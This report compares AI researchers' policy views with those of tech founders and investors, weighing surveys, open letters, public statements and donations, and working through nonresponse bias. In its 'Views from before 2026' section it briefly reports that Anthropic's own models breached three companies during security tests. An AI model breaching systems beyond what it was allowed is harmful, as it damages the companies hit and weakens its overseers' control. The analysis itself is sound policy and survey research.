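# How AI researchers' policy views differ from those of tech founders and investors

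## Who is being compared, and on which policies

Artificial intelligence became a serious political question in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 OpenAI called for licenses for the most powerful models, the European Union rushed to extend its AI Act to them, and governments met for a summit on AI safety. Since then, AI researchers have answered surveys and signed open letters, company founders have published essays, and venture investors have written to legislators and given money to political groups. Many observers conclude from this that the people who build AI want more safety research and more regulation than the people who found and fund AI companies.

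The claim that AI researchers and tech founders and investors hold different policy views combines many separate claims. The researchers include at least two groups (university researchers and the technical staff of AI companies), the founders and investors include at least three, and the policies in question number about eight. Comparing each group of researchers with each group of founders and investors on every policy gives nearly 50 comparisons, any of which could have a different result from the rest. Good data on both sides exist for only a few of them.

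### The groups

In this report, an AI researcher is someone who publishes or does technical research on AI, in a university, a company or government. Surveys differ in how they select such people. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to people with papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* drew its experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics. A person who gives talks about AI in business could therefore be one of Pew's "AI experts" without having done technical research.

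Surveys usually mix university and company researchers because both publish at the same conferences. These samples probably overrepresent university researchers. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and they warn that their method may miss industry researchers who work on products. Whether this matters depends on the question. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and company researchers on how openly researchers should share their work.

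Technical staff are researchers and engineers who are employed by an AI company but do not run it. The most relevant here work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Open letters tend to use the broader term "employees". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement on the speed of AI development, has signatures from 1,386 "employees of frontier AI companies". A copy of the list from the day it came out, posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), includes a recruiter, a public-sector account executive and several sales staff as well as engineers.

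A founder is someone who started a technology company, whether or not they also do research. The founders of frontier companies are few, and most are public figures. Founders of other technology startups are far more numerous, and the same rule can affect them differently. According to CSIS, California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The law is unlikely to hurt a ten-person startup that builds on somebody else's model, but a limit on the free models the startup downloads could hurt it a lot.

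Investors here are people who fund technology companies for a return, mainly venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. The best-known example in AI policy is Andreessen Horowitz. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the US government, the firm describes itself as a leading investor in AI startups and open-source developers and urges the government to put "Little Tech" first in federal policy. Large companies invest too. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor in 2023, as TIME reported, but it also builds and sells AI, so its views are weak evidence of what venture capitalists think.

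### People who belong to two groups

Some of the most prominent people in this debate are both researchers and founders. Dario Amodei is listed first on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of researchers' concern about safety. He also co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, and he now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he also co-founded. Both men signed *Pacing the Frontier* as "employees". University and company roles also overlap. Dawn Song, who signed as a vice president for AI research at Meta, is also a professor at Berkeley, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

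How much this overlap distorts a comparison depends on which group these people are counted in. Of the first 20 signers shown on the letter's website, five have "co-founder" in their job title, and Amodei and Sutskever bring the number of founders to at least seven. Seven people out of 1,386 make almost no difference to what the letter shows about employees, but they are a substantial part of the small group of frontier company founders. Counting them as researchers instead of founders makes the remaining founders look more hostile to AI policy than founders as a whole are, which widens the apparent gap between the two groups.

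The safer convention is to count anyone who started a company as a founder, whatever they have published, and then check whether counting them as researchers changes the answer. This works for signed letters but not for anonymous surveys, where a founder with a recent conference paper could be among the respondents and couldn't be identified and removed. Senior executives who founded nothing, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, are also hard to classify. They help run their companies, so their signatures are poor evidence of what the staff below them think.

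### The policies

People use "regulation" for most of the following, although the first item regulates nobody.

- Funding AI safety research means paying for research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Definitions vary a good deal: Zhang and colleagues told respondents that it covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which takes in plenty of ordinary engineering.
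- Transparency duties require a company to publish how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, treats two other duties as companions to these: reporting serious incidents to the government, and submitting to audits by an independent third party.
- Whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish employees who report wrongdoing or danger. The details matter, because some versions protect only people who report a breach of the law, and a dangerous project may break no law.
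- Liability makes developers answer in court for harm that their systems cause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent foreseeable harm.
- Licensing means that a company needs the government's permission before it releases a model. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, which Bullock calls licensing in all but name.
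- Limits on open-weight models restrict AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot take it back.
- Federal override of state laws, which lawyers call preemption, cancels or blocks the states' own AI rules. It can come with strong national rules in their place, or with none.
- Pacing is deliberate control of the speed of AI development across companies and countries. It differs from a pause: as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports, the signers of the July letter want the means to slow down later and are not asking any company to slow down now.

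People can hold some of these positions without the others, as Amodei does. In June 2025 he argued in the *New York Times* for transparency rules and against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. A year later, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he opposed a ban on open-weight models and supported mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also signed the pacing letter, which came out the next day. He agrees with the venture investors about open-weight bans but with the advocates of strict rules about mandatory testing, so which group he seems to belong to depends on the policy. Support for safety research is also weak evidence of support for more regulation. CSIS notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for investment in research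 on understanding and controlling AI systems, and also for cutting funds to states with "onerous" AI rules.

Legislation makes the sorting harder because each bill combines several policies. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in 2026, combines transparency duties, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Bullock, who works on AI safety law, thinks its federal rules are the best yet proposed but concludes that the override makes the draft harmful on balance. A later Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), combines a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with another override. An investor might support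 either bill for its override, and a researcher might oppose it because the override goes too far. Anyone relying only on a list of supporters and opponents would then mistake the investor for a supporter of regulation and the researcher for an opponent.

A policy's strength matters as well as its type, because a founder who supports "transparency" may be agreeing to very little. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law mostly copied what the leading companies already did, while the California and New York bills both lost their requirements for outside evaluation after industry resistance.

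### Four kinds of evidence, and what they cost

Evidence about people's policy views comes in four main kinds, which require different amounts of effort, risk and commitment from the person providing them. An anonymous survey answer takes a few minutes. Employers can't punish it and no audience rewards it, which is a good reason to expect candor. But it also commits the respondent to nothing. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organization took up work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, which is much easier to say on a form than to do. Only 17% of the people contacted responded (524 of 3,030), so the results could also suffer from nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

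Signing an open letter can put a person's reputation and sometimes their job at risk, though the risk depends heavily on the employer's attitude. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter that accused AI companies of avoiding oversight. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names and that the signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Signing the July 2026 letter was probably much less risky. Anthropic's staff were joining their own chief executive, and OpenAI published a statement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreeing that the world may one day need to pace AI. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy of the list stayed anonymous, so a fair number still saw reason for caution.

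Public statements are the main source on founders and investors, but they are easy to make and often help the speaker's business. When Andreessen Horowitz wrote in August 2024 that a California AI bill would hinder innovation and investment, it was defending companies it partly owns. The letter would probably have looked much the same whatever the firm's partners privately thought about risk, though that doesn't make its argument wrong or insincere. A statement against the speaker's commercial interest is better evidence. Sam Altman's remark that he has discussed the "need" to slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026) seems to fit that description, but less clearly because a slowdown would bind his rivals too. Secondhand reports deserve less weight than either kind of statement. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker repeated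 on a podcast what other people had told him Amodei had said, and Amodei responded with a long post defending his company's approach to regulation (Fortune, 2026).

Political donations are the best of the four for showing that someone cares, because they cost the donor money, but they are much worse for showing what the donor cares about. A super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates, backs or attacks politicians who hold positions on taxes, energy and many other issues besides AI. The size of a donation is also hard to interpret, since a sum that would be a sacrifice for an engineer is trivial for a billionaire.

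### Comparing like with like

Evidence of researchers' views comes mostly from surveys, while evidence of founders' and investors' views comes mostly from their statements and spending. If a researcher answering anonymously sounds more worried than a venture capitalist addressing a legislature, the setting may explain part of the difference. The rest of this report therefore compares the groups on the same policy, in the same period and using the same kind of evidence wherever the data allow.

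The date of each source matters. Zhang and colleagues collected their answers in 2019, and the Pew Research Center collected its in 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Bullock describes a marked shift in the policy debate afterward, including among officials who had dismissed such risks for months. Comparing a 2019 survey with an investor's 2026 statement would mix any difference between the groups with the effects of seven years of change in AI.

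Two open letters from July 2026, which Willison (2026) sets side by side in *Open letters about AI development*, are a poor basis for comparing researchers with investors. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues against restricting open-weight models, and its signatories include the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst. The pacing letter came out four days later. It was signed by individuals rather than organizations, and it concerns a different policy, so a person could consistently support both letters. Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and hundreds of their employees signed the pacing letter.

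## How to read the surveys of AI researchers

About 70% of the AI researchers who answer surveys say that AI safety research should have a higher priority than it has now. The question doesn't mention laws, agencies or penalties, but people often cite the result as evidence that researchers want AI regulated. Few surveys have asked researchers about regulation itself, and the answers vary a lot with the wording. In one survey, most of those who took a side rejected government regulation of language technology, while in another, experts and the public both wanted more regulation of AI.

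### Who answered, and when

Zhang and colleagues collected their 524 responses in September and October 2019. Some of the people they contacted had also answered a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace has since repeated the survey three times with almost the same questions, so her series is the best source on how researchers' views have changed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. In summer 2022 the researchers wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In October 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from six leading venues, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to a random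 subset of respondents. For example, only 263 people answered the question on safety research in 2022, and 1,329 in 2023. This makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them, because the subsets were random.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of a much broader group. The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen AI preprint authors in June and July 2024, did not pay them, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The sample is larger than AI Impacts' but less representative of people who develop AI methods, because the team also wrote to scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of 1,013 US experts also covers a broad group.

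*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in one field, natural language processing (NLP), which covers translation, text generation and other work on human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It counted only people with at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) took part.

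### Wanting research and wanting rules

AI Impacts defines AI safety research as AI-related research that mainly aims to minimize risks rather than make systems more capable. Its examples include making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits. Respondents then say how much society should prioritize such research compared with now.

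In 2016, 49% answered "more" or "much more". The figure was 68% in 2022 (AI Impacts first reported it as 69%) and 70% in 2023. The 2016 survey had only 167 answers to this question, so its margin of sampling error is about 8 points either way, compared with about 6 points for 2022 and less than 3 for 2023. The rise after 2016 is too large to be sampling error, but the small difference between 2022 and 2023 could easily be.

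Zhang and colleagues also got 68% in 2019, but with a broader definition of safety, and they warned that the new definition might explain part of the increase since 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* makes that less likely, because almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and it found nearly the same level of support as Zhang and colleagues did. So the shift was probably real, and most of it happened before ChatGPT.

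It is still a weak signal about policy. The question is relative to the present, so a researcher who thinks safety gets very little attention can say "more" while wanting only a modest amount. It also leaves out what should get less money or attention in exchange. Another part of the survey shows how much such a comparison can matter. Grace and colleagues summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

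The 2023 survey also asked about speed, which is closer to a policy question. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the usual objection that competitors would carry on if one project slowed down. Even so, 38.4% preferred faster progress, 34.7% preferred slower, and 27% were happy with the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey's preprint, reports in its abstract both this disagreement about speed and the broad agreement on safety research.

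Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two attitudes are. If 70% of researchers want more safety research and only about 35% want slower progress, then at least 35% of researchers want more safety research without wanting slower progress. That is half of everyone who supports more safety research, and it is a minimum. The true share is higher if some of the people who want to slow down don't think safety research needs a higher priority. (The two questions went to different random subsets, so the calculation applies to the surveyed population as a whole and carries some sampling error.)

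Even the answers about speed don't show what researchers think of regulation. A respondent who would feel better about slower progress may still think governments would do a bad job of slowing it. Some who want faster progress may support audits or incident reporting if these take developers little time. Someone could also want research first because they think today's tests of dangerous behavior are too crude to write into law.

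### The few questions about regulation

Zhang and colleagues came closest to the subject when they asked how important it is for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" 13 problems, such as surveillance, cyberattacks and failures of critical AI systems. Researchers rated nearly all of them at around 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. But a researcher who wants companies to handle these problems voluntarily could give the same rating as one who wants strict laws. The wording may also have distorted some results. Risks from US-China competition scored only 1.8, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some respondents thought the risks were real but did not expect careful management to help.

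In the same survey, 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review, in which research institutions discuss the possible harms of their work before they publish it, though only 20% agreed strongly. Researchers and their employers would apply this rule to themselves. When asked which organizations they trusted to develop and use advanced AI in the public interest, respondents gave scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations average scores above 2 out of 3, and gave national militaries low scores. A researcher might therefore welcome oversight by an international scientific body but oppose it from a national security agency, and a single question about "regulation" would not show this difference.

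The Pew Research Center asked about regulation directly, in a part of its survey that it published as *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize the result as experts and the public both wanting more regulation. This is better evidence than the 70% figure of whether American AI experts think the government should do more, though the experts surveyed include people who do no technical research.

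O'Donovan and colleagues asked several questions that bear on particular policies:

- Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. This takes for granted that regulators exist and have some role, so it can't show how many respondents want them to have more power.
- Two thirds agreed with a statement that makes the creators of AI systems answerable for what those systems do in the world. That sounds like liability, but the statement doesn't mention courts or compensation, and a respondent could have moral responsibility in mind.
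- Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted either permission from the creators or a way for them to opt out. This is the clearest support for a specific restriction in any of these surveys, but it concerns copyright and consent more than safety.
- Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the team left undefined. Taken at face value, this puts researchers closer to the venture investors than to advocates of limits on open-weight models.

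Some survey questions sound like policy questions but are about research goals. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. Few people would probably favor an unacceptable balance, so this result is weak evidence of what the respondents want governments to do.

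In a 2025 survey on AI systems with subjective experience, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, AI researchers supported immediate regulation less than the public did. The topic is unusual, and doubts about whether such systems are close might explain the result, so it would be a mistake to extend it to rules on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Still, it is evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI always makes people want more regulation.

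#### Where the 41% figure comes from

Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that "the development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments". Of those who took a side, 41% agreed or weakly agreed, a widely repeated figure that seems to show that researchers oppose regulation. It leaves out people who called the question ill-posed, said they knew too little or preferred not to answer. Such answers made up less than 20% of responses to every question in the survey, so between 33% and 41% of all respondents agreed.

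The wording lost detail as other people repeated it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that 41% of the NLP researchers said NLP should be regulated, which is a fair summary. (It also gave 77% as the share who thought private firms have too much influence, where Michael and colleagues report 74%.) Futurism, a technology news site, then wrote that only 41% of NLP researchers thought "AI" should be regulated. Later, Improve the News' *Survey*, a news summary, attributed the view to just 41% of "researchers", without mentioning NLP. This presented NLP researchers' views on regulating their own products as what AI researchers in general think of AI regulation.

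The change matters because NLP includes spelling correction and machine translation as well as chatbots. A researcher could easily want laws on face recognition, self-driving cars or AI in hiring and see no need for one on translation software. Michael and colleagues intended anyone who favored any regulation at all to agree with the statement, but some respondents evidently read it differently. They commented that their answer depended on the use, on whether the rules covered development or deployment, and on whether general laws, such as those on privacy, counted. Michael and colleagues conclude that the result shows general skepticism toward government regulation but is hard to interpret beyond that. That seems right for NLP researchers in mid-2022, but the figure is weak evidence of what researchers now think of rules for frontier models.

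The table gives the question in each survey that comes closest to regulation.

| Survey | When | Answers | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fall 2019 | 524 | Should research institutions review work for harm before publishing it? | 59% agree |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | Should governments regulate NLP systems? | 41% agree |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 (1,329 on this question) | How much should society prioritize AI safety research? | 70% say more |
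| Pew Research Center | 2024 | 1,013 | Regulation itself | Experts want more, as the public does |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Are the creators of AI systems responsible for their impacts? | Two thirds agree |

### A 5% chance of extinction, or 3% of main worries

The best-known disagreement between these surveys is about how worried researchers are. AI Impacts asks for probabilities. In 2023, it asked every respondent to imagine that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked nearly all of them one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents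 gave a chance of at least 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written responses into about 50 categories, with up to three per response. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

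They also criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them see the future. Being good at building AI, they argue, doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. They object that asking for a probability of extinction gives respondents only one way to think about risk, and that a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

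Grace replied to this and other criticism in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and often inconsistent, but she thinks they are still worth having. People used to say that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and she argues that the answers show this is false. She adds that any government decision to rush or restrict a technology depends on some guess about its benefits and harms. In response to the criticism about framing, she says that AI Impacts asks about the same thing in several ways to find out how much the wording matters, and that the questions about extinction got similar answers. She in turn criticizes the London survey, which she says had a much lower response rate and showed no sign of any effort to measure whether nonrespondents thought differently.

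Wording affects some of AI Impacts' results. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than humans, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The answers about extinction are more stable. Of those asked about AI causing extinction for any reason, 47% gave a chance above 10%. Of those asked only about extinction because humans fail to control AI, 51% did, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions and the small difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to treat these numbers as precise. Grace also concedes that many respondents may have had in mind catastrophes other than literal extinction.

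Still, the two surveys' results are compatible, because one measured how likely researchers think it is that AI will cause human extinction, and the other measured what worries them most. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction at some point is 5%, but is almost certain that AI will flood next year's elections with false information. She might well name misinformation as her top worry. Her answers would then match the 5% median in one survey and place her among the 97% who did not name existential risk in the other.

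Researchers can be concerned about a harm without naming it as their main worry, as the London team's own data show. Only 4.0% of respondents named privacy as their main worry, but when the same survey offered a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among the top three. Existential risk ranked 16th in the open answers, but even the largest category was below 11%. The shares also depend on how the answers were grouped. Alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to follow human values and stay under human control, is a separate category with 4.0%. Adding that, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment to existential risk would give at most 12%, about level with malicious use, or less if some answers belong to more than one category.

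AI Impacts, like the London team, found that misinformation ranks first when researchers compare their worries. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme". O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

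*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, a member of the London team, answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data allow, because the survey shows only that existential risk is seldom researchers' *main* worry and has no question that could show how many of them are concerned about it at all. It would be the opposite mistake to infer from a median of 5% that the typical researcher is preoccupied with extinction. In AI Impacts' survey, only about 10% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans.

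Neither number measures support for regulation. One person may think a 5% chance of extinction justifies licensing every large model, while another with the same estimate may think it calls for research and that licensing would make things worse. The 3% figure isn't an argument against regulation either, because governments could also try to regulate fraud, misinformation and malicious use. A researcher who worries most about those might want different rules, and more of them, than one who worries about extinction.

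### What the missing answers could change

In the two surveys with the highest response rates here, at least four out of five people who received an invitation didn't answer. Whether this matters for a majority can be worked out. Let *r* be the share of people who responded, *p* the share of respondents in favor, and *q* the unknown share in favor among everyone else. Support in the whole group is then *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Setting this to 50% and solving for *q* gives the level of support among nonrespondents below which the majority disappears:

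*q* = (0.5 − *rp*) / (1 − *r*)

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 17% of the researchers contacted responded, and 68% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority. Those supporters make up 0.17 × 0.68, or about 12%, of everyone contacted. Reaching 50% would take another 38% of everyone contacted, which is about 46% of the 83% who didn't respond. If support among nonrespondents is lower than that, most of the researchers contacted did not want safety to have a higher priority. The responses alone are consistent with any overall level of support from 12%, if every nonrespondent disagreed, to 95%, if every one agreed.

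For the majority to disappear, though, nonrespondents would have to be at least 22 points less supportive than respondents. This could happen if respondents came from different groups than nonrespondents, such as universities instead of companies, or if people's opinions affected whether they responded.

Differences between groups are probably too small to make nonrespondents 22 points less supportive of more safety research than respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents to the 2023 survey. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, women were 66% as common, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. As a hypothetical example, if industry researchers made up 30% of nonrespondents, they would make up about 18% of respondents. If they were also 30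 points less likely than university researchers to want more safety research, nonrespondents would be only about 4 points less supportive overall. Several such differences could add up, but reaching 22 points would take many of them, all in the same direction.

A more serious worry is that people who care about AI risk might be keener to answer questions about it. To reduce this bias, AI Impacts described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and offered the $50 to give uninterested people a reason to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. In 2022, in what she describes as an informal test, Grace also tried invitations with the logos of different organizations, including one known for its concern about AI risk, and response rates barely changed.

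Some people do refuse because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave nonrespondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, too few to show how common such refusals are. Two of the 12 said they wanted to prevent the results they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI.

AI Impacts' best argument is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as all respondents. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, so such concern probably doesn't explain the 5%. How much opinions differ with interest is less clear. In one table in the journal paper, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In another, the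 median for people who had thought more is 5% for the same outcomes. The tables can't both be right if they describe the same group. These checks also concern extinction, and Grace and colleagues don't report a similar check for the question on safety research, which matters more here.

The argument over which survey had the better response rate is partly about what to count. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of people they emailed who started the survey. About 5% finished, and the team then dropped a fifth of the completed surveys, leaving the 4% that Grace cites. AI Impacts' 15% is the share who answered at least one question in 2023, and 14% reached the end. Whichever way one counts, AI Impacts' rate was about two to three times as high.

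However, a higher response rate helps less than one might expect. If only 5% had responded to Zhang and colleagues, instead of 17%, and 68% of them had been in favor, the majority would disappear if support among nonrespondents were below 49%, instead of 46%. At response rates this low, the overall result depends mostly on the nonrespondents. A survey in which 5% of a random sample answer, for reasons unrelated to their views, is better than one in which 17% answer because they feel strongly.

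By the same formula, the 41% figure for NLP researchers is much less reliable than the 68% for safety research. With 5% responding, most of the whole group would have supported regulation if support among nonrespondents was just above 50%, less than 10 points higher than among respondents. There are also more reasons to suspect that nonrespondents had different views. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey openly as well as by email, and 37% of respondents had heard about it through Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, while members in Asia and the Pacific were badly underrepresented. It is reasonable to believe that NLP researchers were divided about regulation in 2022, but not that most of them opposed it.

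### Views from before 2026

The surveys in the table all date from 2024 or earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, cites news reports of several later events that might have changed researchers' minds. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests. In September one of its researchers resigned with a warning about AI that improves itself, and Amodei proposed a plan to slow the advance of AI capabilities. The surveys also predate the release of Mythos in April 2026.

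Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how to govern it. In the larger surveys, too, researchers agree more readily about a danger than about a policy. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the interviews are useful for learning how researchers reason but can't show how many hold each view.

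The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a regular panel of AI experts in November 2025. The panel includes non-technical as well as technical experts and asks them about AI progress, so it is of limited use for finding out what researchers want governments to do. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objects to a question that makes respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but those answers would also predate the events of 2026.

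The last comparable shock gives reason to doubt that these events made researchers more favorable to regulation. ChatGPT and two widely publicized letters about AI risk came out between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers brought forward by 13 years the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task. Yet support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by only 2 points, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but that probably doesn't explain these results, because researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

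## How to establish what founders and investors want

The best systematic evidence on what technology founders want from government dates from February 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed just over 600 founders and chief executives for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. Most were Democrats who wanted higher taxes on the rich but disliked regulation more than the average Republican voter did. More recent evidence on founders' and investors' views of AI policy comes mostly from essays, open letters and political donations, much of it from a handful of people.

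### The 2017 survey

Broockman and colleagues drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 by Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. They tested questions on some of them, registered their hypotheses, and then tried to survey a separate group of 4,245. Of these, 691 (16%) responded, which is about the rate AI Impacts gets from AI researchers. The researchers removed 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, leaving 603. Most were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. The sample underrepresents companies that had shut down, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked.

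In the same week, the team surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public. They also compared the founders with millionaires in the public sample, but that comparison depends on only about 72 people.

The founders were firmly liberal on most subjects. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% Donald Trump. Large majorities favored free trade agreements (87%), same-sex marriage (96%) and gun control (82%). They also supported taxes that many of them would pay: 83% wanted higher taxes on people who earn over $1 million a year, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.

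Regulation was the exception, as 82% of the founders thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Broockman and colleagues combined seven such questions into an index from 0 to 1, with higher scores for people who want more regulation. The founders scored 0.15 below Republicans in the public sample and within 0.05 of Republican donors. The team also asked all respondents to choose among four statements, each combining a view on regulation with a view on taxing the wealthy to pay for social programs.

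| Statement chosen | Tech founders and CEOs | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy | 18% | 63% | 54% | 29% | 3% |
| Don't regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | 60% | 35% | 36% | 35% | 21% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Don't regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 19% | 2% | 4% | 27% | 75% |

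79% of the founders rejected tight regulation, compared with 62% of ordinary Republicans. Nonresponse probably doesn't explain the majority among founders. By the formula in the previous section, that majority would disappear only if fewer than about 44% of the founders who didn't respond also rejected tight regulation.

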